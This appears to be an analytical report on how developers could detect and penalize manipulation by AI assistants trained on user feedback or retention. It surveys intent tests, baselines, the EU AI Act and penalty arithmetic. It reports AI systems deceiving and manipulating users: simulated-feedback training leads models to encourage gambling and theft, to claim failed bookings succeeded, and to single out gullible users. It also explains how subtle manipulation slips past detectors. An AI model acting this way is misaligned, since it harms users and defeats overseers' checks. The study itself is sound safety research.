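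The obvious way to apply this to the subscription case, making retention independent of the reply, also removes the honest reason for the warning. The developer could tell the model that the contract has just renewed and cannot end for a year, then see whether it still gives the warning. The user would then have no decision to make, so the advice-trained assistant might drop the warning too.

A better variant leaves the decision open but removes the company's stake in it, for example by saying that this is a staff account excluded from the retention figures. This cuts the link between retention and reward rather than holding retention constant. But Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its action affects the outcome and the outcome affects its utility, so cutting either link should remove the intent. A companion variant keeps the company's stake but makes the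 facts irrelevant, because the user has already saved their history and would not come back at any price. The advice-trained assistant should give the warning for the staff account and omit it for the user with the saved history. The retention-trained assistant should omit it for the staff account, but with the other user it should keep the warning or look for another way to make them stay.

One changed reply would prove little. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a model's responses can depend on small details of the prompt and that it is hard to say when a response has meaningfully changed. A developer would need to compare how often the warning appears across perhaps hundreds of paraphrases and check that irrelevant additions, such as the user's favourite colour, don't have a similar effect. A training run like that of Baldo and colleagues produces about 100,000 responses, so testing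 each one with 40 variants would take about 4 million more. The test therefore looks more practical as an occasional audit than as a score for every response.

The model also has to believe the change and infer nothing else from it. Ward and colleagues report a case where this went wrong. GPT-4 translated a French text containing instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that the added sentence may have alerted the model to what the text was, or shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. Similarly, mentioning a staff account might suggest to a model that someone is testing it. If the model doesn't believe the statement, its behaviour won't change and the test will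 find no intent.

### Habits and mixed motives

The test can also miss influence that the reward produced. Ward and colleagues discuss agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. An agent trained on that version kept running to the right even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it. By the behavioural test, it did not intend to get the coin, although its training had rewarded getting the coin. Agents trained with coins in many places did adapt when the coin was moved.

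The retention-trained assistant could be in the same position. It may have learned to list losses whenever anyone mentions cancelling, without representing whether the user will stay. It would then give the same warning to the staff account and pass the test. Its users would still face the same pressure, and the reward for retention would still have caused the habit.

A penalty based on this test could train the model to pressure every user instead of only some. The model can lower its score by ignoring whether retention is at stake, and the easiest way to do that may be to issue the warning to everyone.

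Mixed motives also cause tests to miss an intent. Suppose training rewarded an assistant both for informing users and for retaining them, and either reward alone would have produced the warning. If the developer removes only the stake in retention, the assistant still warns users to inform them. The full definition handles this by fixing both outcomes together. But ten candidate outcomes already give 1,023 combinations, and Ward and colleagues concede that checking every combination is infeasible in practice.

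### Written reasoning and internal activations

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like more direct evidence of intent. In a variant of the banana trial, Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to show its reasoning. The model wrote that it first needed to get the user to say "monkey", and then acted accordingly.

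That trial was an easy case, because the prompt supplied the goal and asked for the plan. A model that acquired its goal from a reward may have no such goal or plan to write down. The retention-trained assistant could truthfully write that the user ought to know about the deleted history, and the advice-trained assistant would write the same thing. Written reasoning is another output of the model, and it may not describe the process that produced the answer. A developer can check this to some extent by editing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. Reasoning that admits to a manipulative plan is still useful evidence, but the lack of an admission is much weaker evidence of innocence. A later section describes what models trained on user feedback wrote in their reasoning.

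A developer can also examine a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing a reply. Carroll and colleagues (2023) considered this promising but speculative for language models. They cited evidence that models trained only on transcripts of a board game can learn to represent the state of the board, and that agents trained to play capture-the-flag have activity patterns that correspond to the status of the flag. If a model similarly represented "this user will probably stay", a developer could check whether that representation affected the model's choice of words.

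But Carroll and colleagues warn that a system may use different concepts from people, so that people might not recognize its plans to influence someone. Training a classifier on activations also requires examples in which the intent is already known. A developer can easily produce such examples by instructing a model to retain customers, but the classifier may then learn to recognize the instruction and miss a tendency to retain customers that came from the reward. Finding a prediction about retention in the activations would not be enough to show intent, since the advice-trained assistant may make the same prediction and ignore it.

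### Manipulation as indifference

Given these difficulties, a developer might ask whether manipulation requires intent at all. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that manipulators need not be aware of intending to manipulate, as long as they intend some aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. The philosopher Michael Klenk sees manipulation as a form of indifference, in which the manipulator wants to influence someone and does not care whether the influence reveals reasons to them.

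This account fits the retention-trained assistant well. Its training rewarded whatever kept people paying and would have rewarded an irrelevant warning just as much, so the reply contained good reasons only by coincidence. The account also covers the assistant that warns out of habit, which passed the test of intent. To detect indifference, the developer varies whether the reasons apply to the user and keeps the company's stake the same. If the assistant still brings up the deleted history with a user who has already saved it, it can't be doing so because the fact is relevant to that user.

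It is hard to say whether indifference to good reasons should be judged in the reward or in the model's individual responses. If it is judged in the reward, almost everything a model learns from users' approval would count as manipulative, even a correct explanation of the seasons, because users can give a thumbs up whether or not they received good reasons. The developer would do better to test whether a particular response changes when the reasons change, but that again takes many controlled variants. Someone must also decide what counts as a good reason for each user, and a fixed response such as a standard safety notice could fail the test even though nobody objects to it.

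### Objective or effect in the EU AI Act

Legal systems differ on whether manipulation requires intent. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation must be intentional in the US but not in the UK. The European Union moved away from requiring intent while drafting its AI Act. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) observed that the words "in order to" made intent a requirement of the draft's ban on manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) of the final Act instead applies to techniques "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person".

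Under the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, a violation requires certain techniques as well as an effect. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and the result must be significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. These conditions must all hold, with a plausible causal link between them.

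The Commission takes the word "purposefully" to cover techniques that are designed to undermine a person's autonomy or that "objectively aim" to do so. It adds that neither the company nor the system has to intend harm, and that the ban covers systems that manipulate people without any human wanting them to, for example because their training data contained many manipulative techniques. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states that the guidelines are non-binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the ban. A year after the ban took effect in February 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had yet announced any action under the Act's list of prohibited practices.

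The retention-trained assistant's reply would probably be legal. Its statements are true and visible to the user, and a few more months of subscription fees are unlikely to amount to significant harm. Article 5 targets the worst cases, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the Commission wants authorities to interpret it narrowly. A training penalty has to deal with ordinary replies far below that threshold.

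### What a penalty loses without intent

Carroll and colleagues object that a definition of manipulation without intent is too broad. Even if it required the behaviour to be covert, harmful and incentivized, it would include accidents that happen while a system tries out different actions. Including accidents is a problem for assigning blame, but less of one for training, where a penalty doesn't punish anyone unfairly. If a model happens to produce a manipulative response during sampling, lowering the reward for that response helps keep the model from learning to repeat it.

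The greater harm is to honest answers, as with any penalty on influence alone. The advice-trained assistant would learn not to mention that cancelling deletes the user's history, and some users would then cancel and lose data they wanted to keep.

The Act avoids much of this problem through its other conditions. Recital 29, in the Act's preamble, also states that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. A developer who built the same limits into a penalty would have to estimate, for each reply, whether the user could still make an informed decision and what they would have decided without the reply.

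## Choosing what to compare the user's reaction with

To measure how much a model's reply influenced a user, a developer has to compare the user's actual reaction with what the user would have decided without it. That decision depends on what would have replaced the reply. The user might have heard nothing, or might have asked a friend who gave them better advice. The developer has to choose one such situation as the baseline.

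The measure is easy to write down. If s(r) is the user's state after a response r, and s(b) is their state under the baseline b, the score is

M = D(s(r), s(b)),

where D is a distance that equals zero when the two states are the same. The state can include beliefs, wishes, moods and choices. If the developer looks only at one yes-or-no decision, the state is a probability, and D can be the absolute difference between two probabilities.

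A penalty on all influence would discourage good answers, so a well-chosen baseline would ideally exclude legitimate influence from the penalty. If the user would have changed their mind once they had the facts, the baseline already includes that change, and the response is penalized only for any change beyond it.

### How the baseline can reverse a ranking

In the invented figures for the subscription case, 60% of users stayed after reply A, which warned about deleted history and higher prices, and 30% stayed after reply B, which only gave instructions for cancelling. The chance that a user cancels is therefore 0.40 after A and 0.70 after B. Suppose it is also 0.70 if the assistant doesn't reply, because most users would find the right button themselves, and 0.45 after a full and balanced answer, which gives the same warning but also mentions what the user would save.

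Compared with silence, A (the warning) scores 0.30 and B (the bare instructions) scores 0. Compared with the balanced answer, A scores 0.05 and B scores 0.25. If the two replies earn the same reward before the penalty, a penalty based on silence trains the assistant to give the bare instructions, and a penalty based on the balanced answer trains it to give the warning. More data about users would not settle which penalty is right, because both use the same facts about how users behave.

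Other baselines give different results. Suppose users have a 0.60 chance of cancelling when they ask. If nobody answers, the chance rises to 0.70 because the next monthly charge annoys some of them. If the company had no assistant, the chance would be 0.55 because some users would ask a friend who remembers the saved history. After long reflection, it would be 0.85 because most users would realize that they never open the old history and would rather have the money.

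| Baseline | Chance of cancelling under the baseline | Score of A (0.40) | Score of B (0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's earlier state | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| No response | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| The change expected without the system | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| A full and balanced answer | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| The user's view after ideal reflection | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

A distance of this kind also ignores how a reply influences users. Suppose a third reply falsely claims that cancelling costs a small fee, and 45% of users cancel after reading it. It scores zero against the balanced answer, although it is a lie. The developer could catch this by also measuring users' beliefs about fees, but would have to know which beliefs to ask about. No baseline can distinguish between the two companies' identical warnings either.

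### What each baseline needs and assumes

Nobody can observe what the same user would have done both with and without a reply, so a developer usually has to compare groups, which must be large to detect small effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.40 and 0.45 at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about 1,500 users. A developer could do this for a few important replies but not for every response in a training run, so a model would have to predict the reactions. Shen and colleagues' results suggest that such predictions would often be far off.

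Group averages can also hide influence. If a reply persuades ten users in a hundred to cancel and ten others to stay, the cancellation rate doesn't change. To detect the influence, the developer would need to know what each user would have done without that reply, which no experiment shows directly.

The user's earlier state is the easiest baseline to measure, because the assistant can ask the user for a rating before it answers. But being asked may make the user think harder, and over a longer period the comparison includes changes the assistant didn't cause, such as the effect of a news story. The larger problem is the assumption that people's existing views deserve protection. If a user wrongly believes that antibiotics cure colds, the assistant would lose reward when the user learns the truth.

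Using no response as the baseline requires a group of users who ask a question and get no answer. The silence itself affects them, since some will assume the app is broken and others will take it as a refusal. Using this baseline also assumes that leaving people alone is harmless. Someone who asks about sudden chest pain and gets no answer may wait until morning, and a reply that sends them to hospital would score as strong influence.

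The change expected without the system is a fairer standard in some ways, because people learn and change their minds whether or not they use an assistant. To estimate it, the developer has to decide what each user would use instead, which might be a search engine, a relative or a competitor's chatbot. This standard also assumes that the influences already in someone's life are acceptable. If a user is about to send money to a fraudster, they would probably send it without the assistant, so a reply that stops them scores badly.

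A full and balanced answer avoids that result because it would mention the fraud. But someone has to write that answer, or instruct a model to write it, and then estimate how users would react. The writer has to decide which facts matter and how much space to give each one. That may be straightforward for a question about a subscription, but people who disagree about abortion also disagree about what a balanced answer would contain. Even when they agree on the facts, the writer has to choose an order. The penalty could also fall on answers that are better than the reference. If the reference explanation convinces 60% of users that a vaccine is safe, and a clearer one convinces 80%, the clearer one has a distance of 0.20.

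The ideal reflection standard compares the user's reaction with what they would conclude given unlimited time, full information and good conditions for thinking. This matches the common intuition that good advice moves people towards what they would have worked out for themselves. But no experiment can observe that conclusion, and it may not exist. Some people might reach different conclusions depending on which argument they considered first. Others might change so much while reflecting that their present selves would not want to be bound by the outcome. Whoever estimates the conclusion also has to decide what counts as good conditions, and could easily choose conditions under which everyone ends up agreeing with the developer.

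### A penalty on preference shifts in recommender systems

Researchers tried two of these baselines in training before chat assistants became common. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues studied software that selects items for a feed. Developers increasingly train these systems to maximize long-term engagement, which gives the systems an incentive to change users' preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy.

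The researchers represented a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and each item as a list of the same length, xₜ. The item's value to that user, uₜ·xₜ, is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The system shows a selection of items, the user picks one, and their preferences may then shift.

The researchers defined a few "safe" preference shifts instead of defining bad ones, and measured how far a system's effects departed from them. One safe reference was the user's initial preferences. The other was how those preferences would change naturally, ideally if the user could take in all the available content and choose freely. Nobody can do that, so the researchers approximated it with a recommender that shows random items.

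The distance between the actual and the safe preferences is the expected value of

Σₜ (uₜ·xₜ − uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ·xₜ),

where the sum runs over all the items the user picked. It measures how much more those items are worth to the person the system has produced than to the person they would otherwise have been. A system that turns a casual viewer into a devoted fan of one genre, then shows only that genre, has a large distance even though the viewer enjoys everything.

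In training, the researchers gave equal weight to an item's value under the user's current, initial and natural preferences. Up to a constant factor, this is the same as taking ordinary engagement and subtracting a third of each of the two distances, so the objective has the penalty form R − λM with two baselines. The researchers describe their use of several definitions of value as a hedge.

They also needed to predict the shifts before deploying a system. They trained a neural network on 10,000 ten-step histories of what users had seen and chosen, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. The network could then simulate how the same users would respond to a new recommender.

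The researchers simulated all the users so that they could check their estimates of preferences, which cannot be observed directly in real people. They also designed the simulation so that a system would gain from manipulation. Users with certain preferences chose more predictably, and a system could get more engagement by shifting other users toward those preferences.

The system trained by reinforcement learning without the penalty concentrated users' preferences in one region. It scored 7.49 for engagement, but the same items scored −0.08 by users' initial preferences and −1.09 by their natural ones. With the penalty, engagement fell to 5.28 and the other two scores rose to 6.21 and 4.57. Engagement therefore dropped by about 30%, which the researchers call slight but a company that depends on advertising would probably notice.

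Those figures come from training with direct access to the simulated users. When Carroll and colleagues trained on the network's predictions instead, the penalty still worked, raising the total of the three values from 3.36 to 15.52. The network also ranked the penalized system above the unpenalized one. But it estimated the unpenalized system's total at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, while its estimate for the penalized system was nearly right. In this case, the predictions were less accurate for the system that changed users more, and a penalty has to be accurate for such systems.

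The study shows that a developer can turn a baseline into a penalty and train against it, at least with simple simulated users. The method is harder to apply to a chat assistant, because a random reply, unlike a random selection of videos, would be gibberish. The developer could use replies from an earlier version of the model instead, but that would treat the earlier version's habits as neutral. The random feed had a similar weakness, since what it showed depended on the catalogue. In the simulation, it also shifted users' preferences, in the opposite direction from the trained systems.

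### Whose preferences should judge a change

A response may be good by the user's preferences before it and bad by their preferences after it, or the reverse. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem in general and gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might instead learn to soothe her worries about health, since that leaves her more satisfied than constant encouragement to eat well. Alice is happy with this afterward, but she would have been horrified by it when she made her original request.

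The paper extends the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which a system's actions change the state of the world. In the extended model, the actions can also change the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how they evaluate the system's actions, including beliefs and emotions. A system influences the person if it changes the probabilities of how their cognitive state develops, compared with a system that always does nothing. This is the no-response baseline, applied to a whole course of behaviour instead of a single reply.

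In one of the paper's invented cases, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who values this at −100 in his natural state and +100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. If the system judges each step by Bob's preferences at the time, the first exposure scores −100, the second brings the total back to zero, and the total is positive from the third onwards, so the system converts him. If it judges every step by his final preferences, conversion is worthwhile immediately. Carroll and colleagues think this second standard is similar to the usual practice of asking people to rate a language model's responses after reading them.

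Judging by initial preferences protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy by this standard is to keep him one, even if he later has doubts. The standard can also lead the system to change someone. Another character, Derek, wants above all to be a poet, though he would hate the life. A system judged by his initial preferences encourages him to become one and keeps encouraging him while he is miserable.

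The paper compares eight standards. One uses the preferences that the person would have had without the system. This allows for natural growth, but the system still pushes Derek into poetry, since his ambition would have remained. Another allows no departure from the person's natural development, and in most of the examples only a system that does nothing satisfies it. A system that considers only the next moment may still choose clickbait, because the user's disappointment comes later. Another standard requires someone to choose one set of preferences as the correct one, which works if the choice is right.

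The standard that the researchers propose themselves requires every possible version of the person to consider the system at least as good as no system. For every cognitive state θ that the person could reach,

EU(π | θ) ≥ EU(inaction | θ),

where π is the system's behaviour and EU is its expected value by the preferences that go with θ. This allows influence that all the versions welcome, such as teaching someone a skill that they will never regret. But Bob's two versions disagree completely, so the system may do nothing for him. The requirement also gives every version a veto, including one that exists only because somebody deceived him.

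Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight standards either permit unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are small and invented, often with only two cognitive states, so they prove that each standard can fail but not how often it would fail with real users. Still, their formal model assumes that the system already knows everyone's possible preferences and how they change, so better measurement would not remove the difficulty.

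The paper also notes that the same numbers can describe welcome influence. Suppose the system shows Bob physiotherapy exercises instead of conspiracy theories. He hates the exercises at first and wants to avoid them, but once he is used to them he values them and wants to continue. If the values are again −100 and +100, the mathematics is identical, but many people would now want the system to keep showing him the exercises. The distance between Bob's earlier and later states is also the same in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them either.

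### Penalizing every change in a person's values

One response is to accept a cautious penalty until someone finds a better one. The AI safety researcher Max Harms proposed such a stopgap while trying to define corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI preserves people's ability to understand it, correct it and shut it down. His measure compares the probability distribution of a person's values given the AI's behaviour with the distribution if the AI did nothing. The similarity is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they do not overlap, and the AI's score falls as the similarity falls.

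Harms acknowledges that the AI would lose score for changing someone's values even through a conversation about the history of philosophy, which the person might be glad of. He also accepts that the penalty could prevent the AI from protecting people against manipulation by others. If a propagandist would have changed someone's values in the AI's absence, the baseline includes the changed values, so an AI that protects the person moves them away from the baseline. Harms suggests a much shorter comparison, in which the AI freezes only for a moment and the baseline values are about the same as the person's current ones. This helps with outside manipulation, but it moves the baseline closer to the user's earlier state and so brings in the faults of comparing with that state. He has since called the whole formal definition critically flawed.

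Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, thinks Harms understated how bad the stopgap is. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he objects that even plain, true information can change what a person wants. If so, penalizing such changes would discourage an AI from telling people facts.

In a reply to the essay, Harms says he meant terminal values, the things someone wants for their own sake, and not the plans they make to achieve them. An AI could tell someone that a shop is closed, because they would drop their plan to go there without changing their values. But Harms thinks it should not change how much they care about pigs by telling them intense stories about pigs suffering. He allows an exception where the story is needed to counteract some other pressure on the person. Byrnes acknowledges that this may be a middle position he had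 overlooked, and asks for more examples of what counts as a terminal goal.

The distinction answers the objection in the case of the shop, but less clearly in the case of the pigs. A user who hears how farmers keep pigs may start to care about pigs for the first time. Or they may have always cared about animal suffering and only now learn that their breakfast causes it, in which case their plans have changed but their values haven't. Both users might say the same things afterwards and stop buying the same products. To score the reply, the developer would have to know which change had occurred, and many people could not say which had occurred in them.

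A score limited to terminal values would also miss a lot of manipulation. The warning about the saved history and a lie about a cancellation fee both change the user's plans but not what the user ultimately wants, so both score zero. Harms combines the value measure with a measure of how much the person's own actions still control what happens to them, which might detect some lies. But a chat assistant probably misleads people about facts more often than it changes their deepest values, so the second measure would have to detect most of the manipulation.

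Another suggestion in response to Harms was to compare the AI's behaviour with other ordinary ways of following the same instruction. If a user asks to learn about philosophy, some influence is part of the request, and the AI should aim for a typical amount. This resembles the balanced-answer baseline but doesn't need a single reference answer. It works only if the ordinary ways are acceptable. If most of the available explanations lean the same way, a fairer one will look unusual.

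### Whether people's goals are definite enough

Byrnes makes a more general argument, which would apply to every baseline. People often do not have settled long-term goals. They are still working out what they want, partly by talking to others. This makes it hard to define good counsel as helping people pursue their own goals and manipulation as replacing those goals with someone else's. When people object to manipulation, they are expressing a preference about how they work out what they want, and that preference is hard to state exactly.

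Byrnes thinks people usually distinguish manipulation from other influence by an intuition about free will. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and they press it, the decision seems to come from Bob's will rather than theirs. But a person's decisions always have earlier causes, such as their upbringing or what they read that morning. The better an observer can predict how such causes will affect someone, the harder it is to say which of them left the person's will intact. People also tend to say "counsel" for influence they approve of and "manipulation" for influence they don't. He concludes that manipulation probably has no precise definition that would be useful for designing a safe AI.

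He is concerned with future AI that has human-like motivations and much greater abilities, and he declines to comment on language models. He fears that such an AI's other goals would override a vague rule against manipulation. A present-day training penalty has a more modest purpose, so vagueness that would be dangerous in that future AI might be acceptable.

One commenter on Byrnes's essay agrees that manipulation has no sharp boundary but thinks people can judge well enough where it lies. A user could tell an AI to avoid anything they would consider manipulation and to ask them about borderline cases. People manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count, as Carroll and colleagues also note. Many other useful categories have vague borders too, such as obesity, which doctors treat although nobody can name the exact weight at which it begins.

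Another commenter replies with the example of an AI that wants as many pink ponies as possible and also wants to avoid anything the user would call manipulation. The AI would search for ways to win the user over that the user would not object to at the time, though an outsider might. Byrnes similarly worries that an AI that learns its standard from human judgement could slowly shift that judgement. For a chat assistant, the developer can reduce this risk by using raters who have not talked to the model, but they would still agree only moderately, as raters did in the earlier studies. Human judgement may therefore be good enough for clear cases and rough averages, but the pony example shows why it could fail when a capable system optimizes against it.

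In a further reply, a commenter disputes that the concept depends on free will. The commenter says deception can be described as one party communicating falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give another party incorrect beliefs, which the second party then acts on in a way that serves the first party's preferences. This description doesn't require decisions to be free of earlier causes. Byrnes answers that the example relies on two ideas he had already considered, namely that one party aims to change the other and that an observer would think the exchange bad.

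The commenter seems right that a developer does not need a theory of free will to penalize an assistant that invents a fee. But the description covers only part of manipulation, since the lonely companion chatbot need not cause any false belief. The mention of partial truths also brings back the problem of telling misleading omissions from harmless ones. A reply can even make someone's beliefs more accurate overall while steering them, by correcting only the mistakes that stood in the way of a sale. The reference to the first party's preferences also brings back the problem of intent.

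### Asking users which changes they would accept

If no outsider can say which changes are legitimate, the developer could ask the users themselves. The runner could then ask for a tough coach, and a user trying to drink less could ask for firm reminders. The developer also wouldn't need a general definition of manipulation, because different users could set different limits.

Whether a user approves of a change depends on when the developer asks. A user who has been brainwashed by a system will be delighted with the result, so approval afterwards is weak evidence. As Byrnes says, users should ideally judge a change before it happens. But people cannot always foresee what they will value. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who at first endorses his unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot that follows his initial preferences will encourage those patterns, even if he would later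 have come to question them.

A developer could require the user's approval both before and after the influence. This blocks brainwashing that the user would have refused in advance and coaching that they later regret. It also blocks some good changes, because people may refuse to consider an argument that they would later be grateful for. Consent in advance is partly a prediction about how the person will feel afterward. In the discussion of Byrnes's essay, one commenter argues that people can consent to influence, which then becomes guidance or therapy, while another observes that a fair number of people agree to coaching or therapy and later feel manipulated by it.

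A more elaborate proposal, which a commenter attributes to the research group ARC, also considers what the person would have thought of the action if the AI had done something else. The AI looks at every action it could take and the future selves each would lead to. It takes an action only if those future selves, on the whole, approve of it. Suppose an extremely persuasive advertisement would make someone want the world full of paperclips. The self who saw it would be pleased, but most of the others would be appalled, so the AI would not show it.

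This is a sensible correction for the bias of asking only the selves who were persuaded, but it needs a rule for weighting the different selves. In the commenter's example, one experience would make a person care one unit more about cats relative to dogs, and nothing would move them the other way. If the selves with and without the experience get equal weight, the person's final position moves by half a unit. If the experience is complicated to arrange, one might give it less weight, which makes the shift smaller. No fact about the person determines the right weights, and a developer would also have to predict what selves who will never exist would say.

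In practice, a developer could ask users simpler questions. Users might choose in their settings whether the assistant may push them to exercise, challenge their political views or try to talk them out of a purchase. The developer could also show a sample of users how their stated views had changed over several months and ask whether they were happy with each change. Carroll and colleagues' model does not explicitly let people evaluate changes in their own preferences, but they suggest that doing so might capture legitimacy better.

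Such answers would be useful as training data, especially where users reject a change as soon as they see it. But most people won't change the settings, and a user who allows the assistant to encourage exercise hasn't specified how much guilt it may use. Users also can't assess influence they don't know about. A user who doesn't know that the assistant left out the cheapest broadband package may sincerely endorse the choice it led them to make.

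## What models learn when manipulation is penalized

No criterion or baseline works in every case, so a developer may decide to train with an imperfect detector. This can help even if the detector misjudges some responses. What the model learns depends on which kind of response gets the highest reward after the penalty is subtracted.

### An example with three kinds of response

Suppose a model can answer a prompt in three ways. An honest response earns an average reward of 0.50. An overtly manipulative one, such as a lie about a cancellation fee, earns 0.90. A subtly manipulative one, such as a slanted selection of true facts, earns 0.75. A manipulation detector flags 5% of the honest responses, 90% of the overtly manipulative ones and 20% of the subtly manipulative ones. If each flag subtracts λ from the reward, the average net reward for each type of response is its original average minus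 λ times its flag rate.

| Response | Reward | Flag rate | Net reward at λ = 0.5 | Net reward at λ = 1 | Net reward at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Overtly manipulative | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Subtly manipulative | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

Without a penalty, overt manipulation earns the most. At λ = 1 it earns nothing, but subtle manipulation now beats honesty by 0.55 to 0.45. For honesty to win, λ must be large enough that

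0.50 − 0.05λ > 0.75 − 0.20λ.

Solving for λ gives the weight at which the two are equal:

λ* = (difference in reward) / (detection gap) = 0.25 / 0.15 ≈ 1.67.

The detection gap is how much more often the detector flags a given kind of manipulation than it flags honest responses. For overt manipulation the gap is 0.85, so a penalty weight λ of about 0.47 is enough to make honesty score higher. A developer who raised λ only until overt manipulation scored below honesty would therefore stop near 0.5, where subtle manipulation still scores well above honesty.

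The required weight rises quickly as the gap narrows. If the detector flagged only 6% of subtle responses, the gap would be 0.01 and λ* would be 25. If it flagged 5%, the penalty would lower the scores of subtle and honest responses equally, and no weight would change their order. The gap can also be negative. A detector that reacts to emotional language might flag honest health warnings more often than calm responses that omit information, and a larger weight would then favor the responses that omit information.

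A large weight also penalizes honest answers, because the detector sometimes flags them. Suppose the model can also give a bland reply that earns 0.30 and never triggers the detector. Once λ passes 4, the bland reply scores higher than the honest one. With the original flag rates, the honest answer therefore scores highest at any weight between 1.67 and 4. But if the detector flagged only 10% of subtly manipulative responses, λ* would be 5, and the honest answer would not score highest at any weight. Subtle manipulation would score highest up to λ = 4.5, and the bland reply would score highest above that.

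### How hard training pushes

Training doesn't jump straight to the response with the highest net reward. Developers usually limit how far a model moves from its starting point, and they stop training at some stage. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for the ideal result of such training. Each response's new probability is proportional to

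(its original probability) × e^(βr),

where r is its reward and β measures how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the original model.

Suppose the model in the example starts with 98% honest responses, 1% overtly manipulative ones and 1% subtly manipulative ones. At β = 10 without a penalty, 33% of responses become overtly manipulative and 7% subtly manipulative. Adding a penalty with λ = 1 nearly eliminates overt manipulation and holds subtle manipulation to 2.7%, which is above the initial 1% but still prevents most of the harm. At β = 50, the same penalty leaves 60% of responses subtly manipulative. A penalty weight below λ* can therefore be adequate for light training but fail when the developer trains harder.

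Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. They prove that training makes it more common on a given prompt exactly when the average of e^(βr), where r is the reward, is higher among the agreeing responses than among the others. Because the exponential gives extra weight to very high rewards, a few highly rewarded agreeing responses can increase sycophancy even if the correcting responses earn more on average. A model that almost never agrees with the false belief before training changes little. In their experiments, agreeing responses often earned more reward than correcting ones, and the models' behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried.

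They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising. If m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among agreeing responses and m₀ is the average among the rest, their formulas imply that the penalty for a single prompt is ln(m₁/m₀)/β. In the example, the penalty on subtle manipulation would be 0.25, the amount by which its reward exceeds that of honesty. A detector that scores subtle responses 0.15 higher than honest ones penalizes them by only 0.15λ more, so λ has to be about 1.67 to have the same effect.

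The difficult part of penalizing manipulation is therefore labelling it, not the mathematics of the penalty. Shapira and colleagues assume a label for whether each response agrees with the user. A reader can often see agreement in the text, but there is no comparable label for manipulation.

### Training on simulated users' feedback

The selection model also assumes fixed kinds of response with fixed flag rates. To see what a real language model learns, Williams and colleagues trained one on feedback from simulated users and then tried several ways of preventing the manipulation that resulted. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developer had already trained it to avoid harmful answers, and put it in four settings:

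- In therapy conversations, users described a temptation such as gambling, theft or drug use and gave good ratings to replies that supported it. The model learned to encourage them. It told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that selling medicine from the pharmacy would be more like a temporary loan.
- In the booking setting, the assistant's booking tool always failed. Users could not see the failure and gave bad ratings when the assistant mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to question whether the user should book at all, or to carry on asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong.
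- In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something risky. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users took the risk.
- In political conversations, users revealed their opinions in their questions. The model was already rather sycophantic and learned to agree strongly even with extreme views.

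The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write about 128,000 opening situations. In each round of training, the current model had thousands of conversations, and another language model, prompted to take the user's perspective, rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They then updated the model with KTO, a training method that needs good and bad examples but not matched pairs, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

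Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. This surprised the researchers, because the method explores only by random sampling and the starting model behaved well in nearly all conversations outside the political and advice settings. Small differences between acceptable replies seem to have been enough to steer training toward whatever earned more reward. The same thing happened with three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

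### Learning whom to manipulate

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore made most of the therapy users respond well to honest advice and kept only a minority exploitable. The model could read a short description of each user, which implied that the exploitable ones were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while behaving properly with everyone else. This policy earned the highest reward because the other 98% rated such encouragement poorly.

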